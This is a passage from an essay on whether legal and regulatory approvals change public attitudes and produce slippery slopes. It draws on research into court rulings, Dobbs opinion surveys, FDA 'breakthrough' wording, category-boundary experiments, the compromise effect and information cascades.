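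Restrictive laws raise the same problem of cause and effect. Esposito reports in *Journal Club* that Roy and colleagues found a strong correlation between the amount of anti-trans legislation in American states and changes in bias against trans people. The laws may have encouraged the bias, but legislators may also have been quicker to pass them where hostility was already growing.

### Rulings that depend partly on chance

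The best way to address this problem is to study laws that changed partly by chance. *How do rights revolutions occur?* (Chen and Yeh, 2022) uses obscenity rulings from the US federal appeals courts. Each of these courts sets precedents for a group of states, and a panel of three randomly chosen judges decides each case. Judges appointed by Democratic presidents were about 10 percentage points more likely than Republican appointees to vote for the progressive side in an obscenity case. A region that happened to draw more Democratic appointees than usual was therefore more likely to get a progressive ruling, whatever its residents thought.

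Chen and Yeh studied obscenity precedents since 1958 and found that progressive rulings made attitudes to sex more liberal. Because the draw of judges does not depend on local opinion, this is much stronger evidence than a rise in support after a popular law. But a ruling can also influence people through something other than the approval or disapproval it expresses. For example, it might make pornography easier to buy, and familiarity might then change people's views. Chen and Yeh found no effect of the rulings on sales of *Playboy* and *Penthouse*, though these two magazines are a small part of the trade.

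The same method gave the opposite result for abortion. In the preliminary paper *Do Policies Affect Preferences?*, Chen, Levonyan and Yeh estimate that one ruling in favour of abortion rights made people in the region 4 to 10 percentage points more likely to say that abortion should be illegal. Rulings against abortion rights made people more likely to say it should be legal, and this effect was larger. The researchers also had 345 data-entry workers type out reports of abortion rulings. Those who typed liberal rulings became more conservative on two measures of abortion views.

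To explain why a ruling sometimes wins people over and sometimes causes a backlash, Chen and colleagues use a model by the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole. In a simplified form, a person does something if:

v + y + μ(H₁ − H₀) > C

Here v is how much a person values doing the act for its own sake, y is any reward or penalty, and C is the cost or effort. H₁ is how well others think of the values of people who do it, H₀ is how well they think of the values of those who don't, and μ is how much the person cares about that opinion. When an act carries a stigma, H₁ is lower than H₀.

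A penalty lowers y, which discourages the act, but it can also change the stigma. People may reason that a court would not bother to restrict something hardly anybody does. Those who had thought the act was rare will now believe it is more common, and people who do it will seem less deviant to them. The stigma may then shrink, undoing some or all of the penalty's effect. Chen and Yeh's typing experiment supports the first step of this reasoning, since reading about a restriction led workers to think the restricted activity was more common.

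Penalties can also weaken a sense of obligation. When Gneezy and Rustichini arranged for some day care centres to fine parents who collected their children late, more parents came late. Bilz and Nadler suggest that parents had felt they owed it to the staff to be on time, but began to treat the fine as the price of a legitimate service.

A simpler explanation for the abortion result may be that many people have convictions about abortion that no court will change. Nadler (2024), in *Expressive law and social norms*, argues that the law may be almost powerless to change views that people regard as part of their core moral values, and that a ruling against those views can make them angry. In one experiment, people who strongly supported abortion rights learned of a legal outcome that either agreed or conflicted with their view. Those who learned of a conflicting outcome were more likely to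 steal a pen they had borrowed, apparently because their anger had weakened their respect for rules unrelated to abortion.

Nadler adds that most people have no strong moral views on most legal questions, such as bankruptcy or product liability. Researchers study same-sex marriage, abortion and pornography because these topics are controversial, so their studies may understate how much the law influences opinion on less controversial ones.

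### What people think others believe

A law can change what people think others believe without changing what they believe themselves. Burke and Sommers found this using an invented society of "Fendles" and "Zorpies". They told 123 participants that Fendles often "gomp" Zorpies, who usually dislike it, and that gomping was either legal or illegal. When it was legal, participants thought the society regarded Zorpies less favourably (50 out of 100, against 59 when it was illegal). They also rated Zorpies' social status lower (35 against 52). But their own feelings about Zorpies did not depend on the law.

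Tankard and Paluck surveyed 1,063 people five times between March and July 2015. Immediately after the actual ruling on same-sex marriage, respondents thought that other Americans were more supportive of same-sex marriage, but their own opinions did not change. In the experiment, personal attitudes had shifted too. Participants in the experiment answered soon after reading one article, whereas survey respondents were living through a national argument in which they had often taken sides. Laboratory experiments may therefore overstate how much a real decision changes minds on a subject that people have already argued about.

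The split matters because people are less willing to voice an opinion if they think few others share it. An approval could quieten the opponents of a measure without persuading them. Researchers who studied opinion in Iowa before and after its supreme court recognised same-sex marriage in 2009 concluded that the ruling had put pressure on some people to change the attitudes they expressed. A pollster can't easily distinguish such people from those who have changed their minds, but someone who has only kept quiet may speak up again on finding that others agree.

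Respondents may have inferred public opinion from the Supreme Court's ruling itself or from the celebrations that followed. Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans' Views Toward Abortion Change?* (2022) points out that *Dobbs* helps to separate these explanations. The Court ended the constitutional right to abortion that it had recognised in *Roe v. Wade*, and the decision set off large protests. People should have concluded that Americans had turned against abortion if they infer public opinion from rulings, and the reverse if they infer it from the public reaction.

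Clark, Paluck and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of a US Supreme Court ruling to restrict abortion rights*, surveyed Americans three times in 2022: before a draft of the ruling leaked, after the leak and after the official decision. They interviewed one group repeatedly and also drew separate samples each time. The leak was unexpected, so a sudden change in opinion is unlikely to have caused it. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

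| Measure | Same people each time | Separate samples |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that other Americans support legal abortion, after the ruling | +2.4 | +2.0 |
| Respondents' own support for legal abortion, after the ruling | No significant change | +2.6 |
| Agreement that *Roe* should be overturned, after the leak | +3.0 | +6.4 |
| The same among Republicans | +5.7 | +12.2 |
| Republicans' view of the Court's legitimacy, over the whole period | +7.8 | +7.1 |
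| Democrats' view of the Court's legitimacy, over the whole period | −11.3 | −11.4 |

People's perception of public opinion moved against the ruling, which suggests that they paid more attention to the protests and news coverage than to the decision. The Court persuaded some Republicans on the narrower question of whether *Roe* should stand, but moral opposition to abortion did not change significantly. The biggest change was in opinions of the Court. If Democrats now trust it less, its next ruling may have less influence on them, whatever the subject.

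Fornaro's *Can Dobbs Change Minds on Abortion?* found no effect in either direction. She gave some of 1,536 American adults an excerpt about the decision, then asked everyone for their own views and their estimate of public opinion. The excerpt made no significant difference to either. Its effect didn't depend on whether participants already knew about *Dobbs*, which counts against the explanation that it failed to change minds because many of them must have known about the decision already. Her result also fits the idea that the public reaction matters more than the ruling, because an excerpt doesn't recreate the protests.

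Clark and colleagues found that *Dobbs* barely changed respondents' moral views, but one factual belief did shift after the ruling. The case concerned a Mississippi law that banned most abortions after 15 weeks of pregnancy. Respondents' average estimate of when a fetus can survive outside the womb fell from above 15 weeks to below it. Doctors usually put that point at about 24 weeks, and a constitutional ruling is no evidence that it comes earlier. Respondents apparently took the legal limit as a guide to a medical fact.

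## How people decide what principle was approved

People can misread the reason for a decision, just as respondents inferred a medical fact from *Dobbs* that the ruling had not decided. Volokh stresses that the slippery slope depends on the reason people believe was behind the approval. That reason may be broader than anything the authority had in mind.

His main example is the camera that photographs drivers who run red lights. Someone who decides these cameras are a good idea because a city uses them could infer either of two principles. The narrow one is that the government may enforce traffic laws with cameras that photograph only people who are breaking them. The broad one is that the government may record everything people do in public.

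Suppose the city then proposes cameras on every street to prevent crime. The broad principle fully supports this plan, but the narrow one doesn't, because most of the people recorded will have done nothing wrong. Two residents who approve equally of the red-light cameras can therefore disagree about the street cameras.

Madison's objection to the tax for Christian ministers also depended on how broadly people read the principle behind it. He feared that a government with the power to collect threepence for Christianity could go on to establish a single sect. The bill's preamble supported both a broad and a narrow reading. It spoke of religion's tendency to "correct the morals of men", which suggests that the state may compel any religious act that improves behaviour. It also promised to treat all Christian denominations alike, which suggests only that the state may collect a modest tax and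 share it out evenly. Madison's fear follows only from the broad reading.

Madison could not know which reading Virginians would remember. While legislators debate a law, their reasons are fresh in people's minds. Years later, the law is still in force but few people recall the debate, so advocates of B can cite A in support of a different principle. The Volokh Conspiracy concludes that Madison may have been right to consider the worst case. If B is bad enough, even a small chance that A will lead to it can be a reason to oppose A.

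### The reasons in *Smith v. Maryland*

Courts publish their reasons, so people should find it easier to tell what principle a court has approved. But Volokh's most detailed example, the pen register ruling, suggests that people may still get it wrong.

In March 1976 a man robbed Patricia McDonough in Baltimore and then began making threatening calls to her. The police suspected Michael Lee Smith and asked the telephone company to record the numbers dialled from Smith's home, without getting a warrant. In the Supreme Court's *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), five of the eight participating Justices held that this was not a "search" under the Fourth Amendment, so the police had not needed one. Volokh finds three main reasons in their opinion:

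- A pen register discloses little, because it records numbers and not conversations.
- Callers don't actually expect the numbers to stay secret. They see their long-distance calls listed on their bills, and most phone books tell them that the company can help trace nuisance calls.
- People who voluntarily hand information to a third party, such as a telephone company, take the risk that it will pass the information to the police.

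The point about callers' actual expectations applies poorly to the internet. Internet providers did not bill customers by the web page or send them lists of the pages they had visited, and Volokh thinks few customers expected providers even to store the addresses. Yet when Congress debated internet tracking in 2001, he found this reason "nowhere to be seen". Its absence is more telling because even the opponents of tracking, who would have gained most from raising it, left it out.

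Volokh infers that people had largely forgotten the point about expectations, and so accepted a broader principle than the one the Court relied on. But a lawyer in 2001 could have remembered callers' expectations and left them out because they were legally unnecessary. Under the test the Justices applied, a caller had to show both that he expected privacy and that society would regard the expectation as reasonable. The Justices thought Smith probably failed the first requirement, then added that "even if he did" expect privacy, the expectation was not legitimate. The third-party reason was therefore enough to decide the case.

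The facts of the case support this explanation. Smith's call to McDonough was local, and telephone companies usually kept no record of local calls. The majority said this made no difference because the company was free to record the number.

One of Volokh's footnotes gives a clearer example of a missing reason. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Court upheld a ban on distributing child pornography. On Volokh's reading, the Court needed two reasons to reach that result. Distribution encourages people to produce the material, and producing it involves the sexual abuse of children, an exceptionally serious crime. Supporters of a later ban on videos of cruelty to animals argued by analogy to child pornography, but they used only the first reason and left out how serious the crime was.

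Later courts extended *Smith* to the internet. In *United States v. Forrester* (2008), the Ninth Circuit held that collecting the addresses on a suspect's emails and the IP addresses of the websites he visited was analogous to using a pen register. In an amended passage, the court wrote that internet users "should know" that their providers use this information to route messages. The Justices in 1979 had at least pointed to bills and phone books as evidence of what callers did know, but a court doesn't need such evidence if it asks only what users should know.

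The third-party reason is also the one journalists remember. Reason's *The Supreme Court's Next Big Fourth Amendment Case* (2026), a preview of *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), gave only that reason when it summed up *Smith*. In *Chatrie*, police investigating a bank robbery had obtained location records from Google. The government argued that Okello Chatrie, one of the customers the records identified, had given up his privacy by letting Google collect them.

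The majority disagreed and, following *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), held that the third-party principle does not reach phone location records. These records reveal far more than a list of dialled numbers, and people do not share them in the ordinary sense, because using a phone creates them. The Justices thus turned the first reason in *Smith*, that a pen register discloses little, into a limit on the principle.

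An over-broad reading can therefore be corrected, but this correction took 39 years and came from judges, whose job is to reread old opinions. The correction is also incomplete. Fallon, a lawyer at the firm Robinson+Cole, notes that Pennsylvania's supreme court has held that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google search records. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) says *Chatrie* casts serious doubt on the third-party principle for digital information, but accepts that one might still argue the principle covers search terms.

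Volokh also looked beyond lawyers, judges and journalists to a wider group of speakers, counting how often people shortened a famous remark by Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes. Holmes wrote in 1919 that free speech would not protect a man "falsely shouting fire in a theater". Volokh found the phrase in 333 American news reports up to the end of 2001, but only 72 had "falsely" in front of it. A few of the reports were not about free speech.

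The word "falsely" limits the remark to dangerous lies and excludes true alarms, which may save lives. Without it, the remark seems to support restricting any speech that causes trouble, and people used the shortened version against a Ku Klux Klan rally and a school anarchy club. The count doesn't show what they believed, since some may have known the full sentence and preferred the version that helped their case.

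### When decisions accumulate

People who look to the law for guidance often consider a group of decisions, which seems to deserve more deference than a single one. They are even less likely to remember the details of each decision than if there were only one, so they look for a simple pattern. The Volokh Conspiracy describes two ways the pattern can mislead them.

Exceptions can weaken a rule as they accumulate. American police generally need a warrant to search, and a single exception does little harm because people still think of the warrant requirement as the rule. A second may do no further harm, especially if both cover emergencies and so can be seen as one exception. But as unrelated exceptions pile up, some people will conclude that there is no longer much of a rule. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in 1991 that the warrant requirement had become "so riddled with exceptions that it was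 basically unrecognizable". An exception can therefore change attitudes by weakening the principle against the next step, even when nobody takes a broad principle from the exception.

The effect of a new exception is hard to predict from the effect of earlier ones. Even if the first three did no visible damage, people may conclude from the fourth that the rule no longer holds. Volokh rejects the view that a society loses nothing by compromising again on a principle it has already compromised.

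In the other pattern, people merge several limited rules into one unlimited principle. Volokh's example is intellectual property. Copyright stops you from copying an author's expression but leaves you free to use the facts and ideas. Trademark law restricts the use of certain words and symbols in advertising but not in news articles. The right of publicity lets people control the use of their names commercially, but not in biographies or novels. The Supreme Court has generally upheld such laws because they are narrow.

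Some judges and commentators have concluded that legislatures may restrict speech whenever they call the restriction a property right. In a 1989 flag-burning dissent, Chief Justice William Rehnquist suggested that the government could ban flag desecration because it had a limited property right in the flag.

Volokh's explanation is that the laws all share the idea of property, while each has its own limits. Someone who learns about three of them meets the idea of property three times and each limit only once, so the shared idea is easier to remember. If he is right, a series of careful approvals could mislead people more than one careless one. But he inferred this from what lawyers and politicians wrote, and did not ask members of the public what principle they had taken from the law.

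### What people think drug approval means

Research on medicines comes closer to addressing that question. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug when it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks for a stated use, but many people think the standard is higher. Global Family Doctor's *Communicating uncertainties about prescription drugs to the public* summarises a 2011 trial in which Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin questioned 2,944 American adults from a national research panel. They found that 39% believed the FDA approves only "extremely effective" drugs, and 25% believed it approves only drugs without serious side effects.

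Much is still uncertain when a drug goes on sale. Schwartz and Woloshin, in *Communicating uncertainty about benefits and harms of pharmaceutical products*, give the example of Tysabri, which came off the market soon after launch because two patients developed an unexpected and often fatal illness. It returned once researchers identified the risk factors, but new cases then appeared among patients thought to be at low risk.

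*A Randomized Trial Testing US Food and Drug Administration "Breakthrough" Language*, published by Tamar Krishnamurti and colleagues in 2015, tested the effect of a single official word. The FDA calls some drugs "breakthrough therapies" to speed up their development, before anyone knows whether they help patients live longer. Each participant read one of five descriptions of a lung cancer drug. According to The Rheumatologist, one gave only the facts, including that tumours shrank in about half the patients and the effect lasted seven months. Others added the word "promising" or "breakthrough".

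Fierce Pharma's *JAMA: 'Breakthrough' talk in FDA press releases could unfairly sway consumers* reports that about 25% of people who saw a drug described as "breakthrough" or "promising" thought it was "very effective", compared with 11% of those who saw only the facts. Up to 60% of those who saw either word called the evidence strong, compared with 43% of those who saw neither. All participants had read the same evidence, so the extra confidence came from the wording. But "promising" has no legal meaning, and it raised confidence about as much as the official "breakthrough" designation did. Participants may therefore have been responding to any favourable adjective and not to the FDA's authority.

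At the end of the survey, more than 90% of participants chose a drug labeled "breakthrough" over one without the label to treat a life-threatening condition, according to Consultant360's *FDA's 'breakthrough drug' terminology confuses the public*. That choice can be reasonable for someone with no other information, because the FDA gives the designation to drugs that seem to improve on existing treatments. But 31% of those who read the "breakthrough" description wrongly thought the drug was proven to save lives.

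Doctors seem to make similar mistakes. *Physicians' Knowledge About FDA Approval Standards and Perceptions of the "Breakthrough Therapy" Designation* (Kesselheim, Woloshin and colleagues, 2016) followed up earlier research on the public by studying physicians. According to Fierce Pharma's *What does 'breakthrough' mean to docs and consumers?*, the combined results point to a risk that both groups are more enthusiastic about new drugs than the evidence justifies. If trained prescribers misunderstand what an approval means, a lack of technical knowledge can't fully explain the misunderstanding.

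In these studies, people inferred more from an official decision than the officials had found, but the researchers asked only about the approved or designated drug. Someone who believes that the FDA approves only extremely effective drugs might also be more willing to accept a drug for an unapproved use, but researchers would have to ask about that separately.

### Preventing over-broad readings

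The simplest remedy is for an authority to state its reasons and give examples of cases those reasons do not cover. Volokh thinks this might help but doubts it is enough. In *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard Broadcasting* (1977), the Supreme Court allowed a performer to sue a television station that had shown his entire act. The Justices stressed that they were not considering the more common claim, in which people object to the use of their name or likeness, but courts have still regularly cited the case as settling that claim.

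A limit can also fail even when people remember it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judicial-Judicial Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes and the Extension of Precedent* describes a hypothetical ruling that lets the government punish racial, sexual and religious epithets, but no others, because they are "low-value speech". The ruling might persuade a later judge to accept an exception for low-value epithets, but she might see no good reason to limit it to those three kinds.

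A limit is therefore more likely to last if people find the reason for it as convincing as the reason for the approval. If Utah's officials say only that a doctor must review the chatbot's orders at first, people may see the review as red tape. If officials add that nobody yet knows how often the chatbot will miss a dangerous combination of drugs, people can see what officials would need to learn before they could safely end the review.

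Schwartz and Woloshin's drug trials tested whether plain explanations work. Participants chose between two cholesterol drugs, one known only to lower cholesterol and the other shown to reduce heart attacks, and between two heartburn drugs, one new and one approved eight years earlier. Some participants read a short explanation, for example that it takes time to establish a new drug's safety. Others read the explanation and advice on which kind of drug to ask for, and a control group read neither.

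| Choice | No explanation | Explanation | Explanation and advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol drug shown to reduce heart attacks | 59% | 71% | 71% |
| Older heartburn drug | 34% | 53% | 53% |

The advice added nothing, so people could apply the information themselves. In both cases, the explanation produced a net shift equal to about 29% of those who would otherwise have chosen the other drug (12 of 41 percentage points, and 19 of 66), but most of that group did not change. The choices were also hypothetical (Medical Xpress, *U.S. public may not be aware of important uncertainties about drug benefits*, 2011), and patients with a real prescription may pay more attention or follow their doctor.

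Explanations had a larger effect on the specific error about "breakthrough" drugs. Two of the descriptions in Krishnamurti's trial added details such as a warning that continued approval may depend on further trials. Between 10% and 16% of the people who read these thought the drug was proven to save lives, compared with 31% of those who read "breakthrough" without the added details. An editorial published with the study, quoted by Reuters (2015), urged Congress and the FDA to abandon the word. Replacing it with "promising" would achieve little, given how participants responded to that word.

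In these trials, people read the explanation in the same survey that tested them. Most people learn of an approval from a headline or an advertisement, which may leave out the qualifications. The disclaimers that AI testing bodies attach to their findings may be left out in the same way. Schwartz and Woloshin note that their explanations were short enough for television advertisements, so they could at least appear where people hear about drugs.

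Volokh suggests that judges adopt a rebuttable presumption against change. If the case for a new exception to free speech or the warrant requirement is close, a judge who cares strongly about the rule might vote against the exception because people may later simplify it into something broader. Strong reasons for the exception would override the presumption.

An invented example shows why Volokh confines this to close cases. Suppose B would do 200 units of harm, and approving A makes B 5 percentage points more likely. The expected harm is 0.05 × 200 = 10 units. If A brings a benefit of 50, the judge should approve it. If A brings a benefit of 8, the expected harm outweighs it. The result depends on the 5-point estimate, however, and nobody has measured such a figure for any real decision. Refusing A is also risky, because voters may react against what they see as obstinacy and end up supporting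 B, as he notes.

Critics reply that a decision-maker should not distort a sound decision for fear that others will misread it. Volokh cites a quip, attributed to the legal historian Frederic Maitland, mocking people who refuse to make "a sound decision today" because they might have to draw "a sound distinction tomorrow". The quip does not fully answer Volokh, who worries that other people will fail to draw the distinction. But he accepts that a judge may reasonably ignore this danger, on the grounds that her duty is to decide the case before her as well as she can and that the fear of misreading is speculative.

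This reply is strongest where the person seeking approval has a right to a decision on the merits. A legislature considering red-light cameras can treat the public's likely reaction as one more consequence of the law. But if a drug regulator rejected a useful medicine because the public overrates its approvals, patients would go without the medicine over a misunderstanding that the regulator could have partly corrected with a few sentences on the label.

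## From accepting the first step to accepting the next

A person can accept A, infer a broad reason for it and still resist B. Approval of A could lead her to accept B in at least three ways. B may share A's justification, A and B may come to seem like the same kind of thing, or B may look less extreme once A is in force.

### When B shares A's reason

In the earlier calculation, an approval raised a person's belief that a measure was sound from 0.5 to 0.73. Suppose she thinks A is sound only if a broad principle is, such as that software may do work the law has reserved for doctors. If the principle is sound, she puts the probability that B is acceptable at 0.8, and if it isn't, at 0.2. Before the approval:

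P(B acceptable) = (0.5 × 0.8) + (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.50

After it:

P(B acceptable) = (0.73 × 0.8) + (0.27 × 0.2) ≈ 0.64

So the approval raises her belief in A by 23 percentage points and her belief in B by 14, although the authority never looked at B. The result depends heavily on the reason she infers, as these invented figures for the Utah chatbot illustrate.

| Reason she infers for approving A | B acceptable if the reason is sound | B acceptable if it isn't | Belief in B before | Belief in B after |
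|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software may do doctors' work | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Checked refills save doctors' time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A doctor's check is what makes refills safe | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

Belief in A rises to 0.73 in every row, so a survey about A alone could not distinguish these three people.

A 14-point rise may not change what she supports, either. If she is willing to back any measure that is probably acceptable, 0.64 is enough, but she still opposes B if she wants to be 90% sure before software renews prescriptions unchecked.

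### When A and B seem alike

Most everyday categories have no sharp boundary, so people learn what belongs in them from the cases others have already included. If a vet calls a 10 kg dog underweight, you will probably think that a 10.5 kg dog of the same breed is underweight too. Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2011), in *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument*, proposed that many slippery slopes work this way. Putting the first step in a category such as "acceptable medical practice" widens the category, and the next step may then fall inside it. They call this category boundary re-appraisal.

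Corner's doctoral thesis, *The Bayesian Approach to Informal Argumentation* (2008), describes three experiments on the idea. In the first, 60 psychology students read that Finland bans building in areas with an unusually high number of large animal species. The government had refused protection to areas with 114 and 149 species and granted it to areas with 224 and 259. Some students then learned that it had also protected an area with 194 species, while others learned that it had protected one with 218. Both groups had to decide whether an area with 179 species qualified.

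Eleven of the 15 students who had read about the area with 194 species said yes, compared with none of the 15 who had read about the area with 218. The remaining 30 students instead judged a slippery slope argument that protecting the area with 194 (or 218) species would lead to protection for the one with 179. They found the argument more convincing when the two areas had closer numbers of species, giving it an average rating of 4.0 for the area with 194 and 2.6 for the area with 218.

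The students had good reason to answer as they did. Suppose the government's cut-off is equally likely to lie anywhere between the highest species count it has refused and the lowest it has protected. If it has refused an area with 149 species and protected one with 218, an area with 179 has a 43% chance of qualifying (30/69). If it has also protected an area with 194, the chance is 67% (30/45). But this is a reason to change one's mind about the government's rule. The students had no objection to protecting the last area, whereas in a real slope, people who oppose B have to stop opposing it.

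The second experiment tested whether the same person would change their answer. Forty students first learned that the area with 218 species was protected, and most said that the one with 179 did not qualify. After they learned that the area with 194 was also protected, half said that the one with 179 qualified. Nobody who had already said so changed their mind.

The third experiment used crimes instead of numbers. On an invented island, every crime carried a sentence of either less than 20 years or at least 20 years. Burglary and arson were in the lower tier, and manslaughter, rape and murder were in the upper one. The 52 students considered two more crimes. The first was assault with a knife for some students and assault without a weapon for others, and the second was always assault with a gun. The students rated the argument that putting the first crime in the lower tier would lead to the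 second being put there too. Then they learned that the islanders had put the first crime in the lower tier, and said whether the second should also go there.

| Rating from 0 to 10 | First crime: assault with a knife | First crime: assault without a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the slippery slope argument | 5.0 | 2.7 |
| Assault with a gun should join the lower tier | 5.2 | 3.8 |

This is closer to a moral question, but Corner told the students to ignore what would be right in real life. Everyone also learned that the first crime had been placed in the lower tier. The experiment therefore shows that students were more likely to put the gun crime in that tier when the first crime was similar to it, but it can't show where they would have put the gun crime if the islanders hadn't already classified the first one. The students had also just rated an argument predicting the slide, and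 some may have wanted to be consistent with their rating.

The 2011 article also reports that the more confident people were in their classifications, the stronger they found the slippery slope argument. The strength of this correlation depended on how similar A and B were.

People seem to expect one step to make the next more likely. In *Slippery Slope Arguments imply opposition to change*, Haigh, Wood and Stewart gave 45 students 24 arguments that one step (A) will lead to another (B), such as the claim that legalising voluntary euthanasia will lead to legal involuntary euthanasia. On average, the students put the probability of B at 0.18, and at 0.25 if A happened. But they answered both questions directly below an argument that A leads to B, which may have suggested the difference to them. They were also predicting what a society would do, and were not asked whether A had changed their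 own view of B.

### When B becomes the middle option

B can also gain support even if it doesn't resemble A, because many people dislike extremes. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Attitude-Altering Slippery Slope and Extremeness Aversion Behavioral Effects, Plus …* gives the example of gun control. At first the main options are no ban, a ban on small, cheap handguns (A) and a ban on all handguns (B), and B looks like a large step. Once A is law, people may stop considering having no ban, and the options may become A, B and a ban on all firearms, which puts B in the middle.

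Volokh's evidence comes from shopping. Simonson and Tversky (1992), in *Choice in Context*, asked people to choose between Minolta cameras.

| Camera | Share choosing it from two models (106 people) | Share choosing it from three models (115 people) |
|---|---|---|
| X-370, $169.99 | 50% | 22% |
| Maxxum 3000i, $239.99 | 50% | 57% |
| Maxxum 7000i, $469.99 | not offered | 21% |

When a third, more expensive camera was added, the share of people choosing the middle model rose, although you would expect a new option to take buyers from both of the others. The middle model had been as popular as the cheapest, and now more than two and a half times as many people chose it. People might have learned something about the market from the most expensive model, such as that $239.99 was not a high price. To check, Simonson and Tversky repeated the experiment, this time showing everyone five cameras,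 including these three, before they chose, and got the same result.

Kelman, Rottenstreich and Tversky (1996), in *Context-Dependence in Legal Decision Making*, found the same preference for the middle in legal decisions. Brest (2006), in *Amos Tversky's contributions to legal scholarship*, recalls that their mock jurors chose from either two or three grades of homicide. A grade of homicide should get more votes when a graver one is also available, even if the facts are identical.

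The compromise effect has held up fairly well in laboratories. Neumann, Sinha and Böckenholt (2011), in *The Impact of Research Design on the Compromise Effect*, describe it as sizeable and robust across many scenarios, but add that Simonson himself has questioned how far such findings apply outside experiments. A related effect looks weaker. People sometimes think better of an option when a similar but plainly worse one appears beside it, so an unattractive further step might make B look better. In an experiment that Guthrie describes in *Panacea or Pandora's Box?*, the share recommending one legal settlement rose from 50% to 74% when the choices included an inferior version of it. But *The Limits of Attraction* reports attempts to repeat five studies that had found this effect with realistic products, two of them by Simonson and Tversky, and none of the attempts reproduced the original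 result.

The camera experiment also doesn't test a step that Volokh's argument depends on, because the researchers added the third camera themselves. In politics, approving A would have to bring a more extreme proposal into the debate or push the original position out of it. If opponents of A keep campaigning for repeal, the original position stays in the debate and B remains at one end of the range of options. Advocates of B can also make it look moderate by proposing something more extreme, whether or not anyone has approved A.

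Another of Simonson and Tversky's tests suggests that A can help B just by being offered. People split almost evenly between a $39.99 cassette player (51%) and a $149.99 one (49%). When the options also included a $64.99 model, only 9% chose the cheapest, while 43% still chose the most expensive. If voters behaved like this, proposing A as a middle step would draw much more support from the status quo than from B, even before any authority had made a decision.

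### When the authority stops at A

Approval of A can also make people less likely to accept B. If the authority approved only A, they may conclude that it considered B and found it unacceptable.

The earlier figures show how much this could matter. The authority approved 80% of sound measures and 30% of unsound ones, so it turned down 20% of the sound and 70% of the unsound. Suppose it judged B in the same way and turned it down. Before taking the refusal into account, the person in the first row of the first table put B at 0.636. Now:

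P(B acceptable | B refused) = (0.636 × 0.2) / (0.636 × 0.2 + 0.364 × 0.7) ≈ 0.33

She ends up more doubtful about B than she was before the authority approved anything. If the authority never considered B, she learns nothing from its silence and stays at 0.64. Much therefore depends on whether people think the authority rejected B, postponed it or never considered it. When officials describe a review by doctors as an initial phase, this suggests that B was postponed, which does little to discredit it.

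Even an explicit limit may not bind later courts, as with *Zacchini*. In *Griswold v. Connecticut* (1965), the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on the use of contraceptives, relying on the rights of married couples. According to Volokh's *Same-Sex Marriage and Slippery Slopes* (2005), four of the seven Justices in the majority thought the case set no precedent for a broader right to sexual autonomy. The Court still relied on *Griswold* to give unmarried couples the same right in 1972, recognise a right to abortion in 1973 and strike down bans on gay sex in 2003. But Volokh allows that *Griswold* may not have caused the later decisions, since changing attitudes to sex could have produced them all.

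### When authorities copy each other

Several approvals should persuade people more than one does if each authority decided independently. With the same approval rates, one approval raises belief in A from 0.5 to 0.73, two raise it to 0.88 and three to 0.95. If the second and third authorities merely copied the first, belief should rise only to 0.73.

Authorities can end up copying each other even when all of them are careful. In a hypothetical example, regulators in several countries review the same product in turn. Each sees the earlier decisions, does its own review, and approves the product if it is more likely sound than not. The reviews are favourable for 80% of sound products and 30% of unsound ones.

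1. The first regulator's review is favourable, so it approves.
2. The second regulator's review is also favourable, so it approves. An unfavourable review would have brought its estimate down to 0.43 and it would have refused, so this approval is real evidence.
3. The third regulator's review is unfavourable. After two approvals that only brings its estimate down from 0.88 to 0.67, so it approves anyway.
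4. The fourth regulator knows that the third would have approved whatever its review found. It learns nothing from the third approval, faces the same choice and approves as well.

Economists call this an information cascade. A citizen who treats ten approvals as independent will be almost certain that the product is sound, but the approvals reflect the results of only two reviews and justify a probability of 0.88. The other eight reviews could all have been unfavourable, and the public would not know unless the regulators published them.

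A cascade raises confidence in B less than confidence in A. In the first example, someone who is certain of the principle behind A still has only 0.8 confidence in B, so no number of approvals of A can raise it further. But authorities can also rely on each other's decisions from one step to the next. Volokh reports that when the highest court in Massachusetts required the state to recognise same-sex marriage, it relied partly on the legislature's earlier ban on discrimination by sexual orientation. In 1989 a *Boston Globe* editorial had assured readers that the ban would not put the state on a slippery slope towards gay marriage. A citizen who later treated the legislature's and the court's decisions as two separate judgements in favour of gay rights would have counted part of the evidence twice.

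### Medical and recreational cannabis

Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *And the Next Thing You Know*, found only a few lines of empirical research on the psychology of slippery slope thinking. Cannabis offers one of the few direct tests of how approving one step affects acceptance of the next, because many places allowed medical use before debating recreational use.

In *Examining effects of medical cannabis narratives on beliefs, attitudes, and intentions*, Sznitman and Lewis (2018) randomly assigned 396 Israelis to watch one of several videos about medical cannabis. In some, a patient told how the drug had relieved his symptoms, while others gave equivalent information without a story. The stories improved attitudes to recreational cannabis indirectly, by improving attitudes to medical cannabis.

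An indirect effect of this kind combines two links. The first is the video's effect on attitudes to medical use, which is fairly secure because the video was randomly assigned. The second is the effect of those attitudes on attitudes to recreational use, which is less secure because attitudes to medical use were not randomly assigned. People may approve of both medical and recreational cannabis because they are more liberal or have friends who smoke it. In that case, changing their view of medical use might not change their view of recreational use.

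The experiment also provides little evidence about official approval, because it varied how a patient's experience was told, not whether a government had allowed the treatment. A companion paper, *You Brought it on Yourself*, traces the stories' effect on attitudes to medical cannabis to viewers' absorption in them and identification with the patient, which is a different mechanism from deference to a regulator. Viewers were also more favourable when the patient was not to blame for his illness, but Pulido, in *Relationships Between Medical Cannabis Narratives and Beliefs, Attitudes, and Intentions*, could not confirm the earlier findings about blame and stigma with participants recruited online.

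In opinion polls, support for legalising marijuana in the United States rose from 24% in 1988 to 66% in 2018, a period in which many states allowed medical use and some went on to allow recreational use. Researchers who studied the rise wrote in The Conversation that support had grown no faster in states that legalised marijuana than in the rest. If a state's approval changed its residents' minds, support should have grown faster there.

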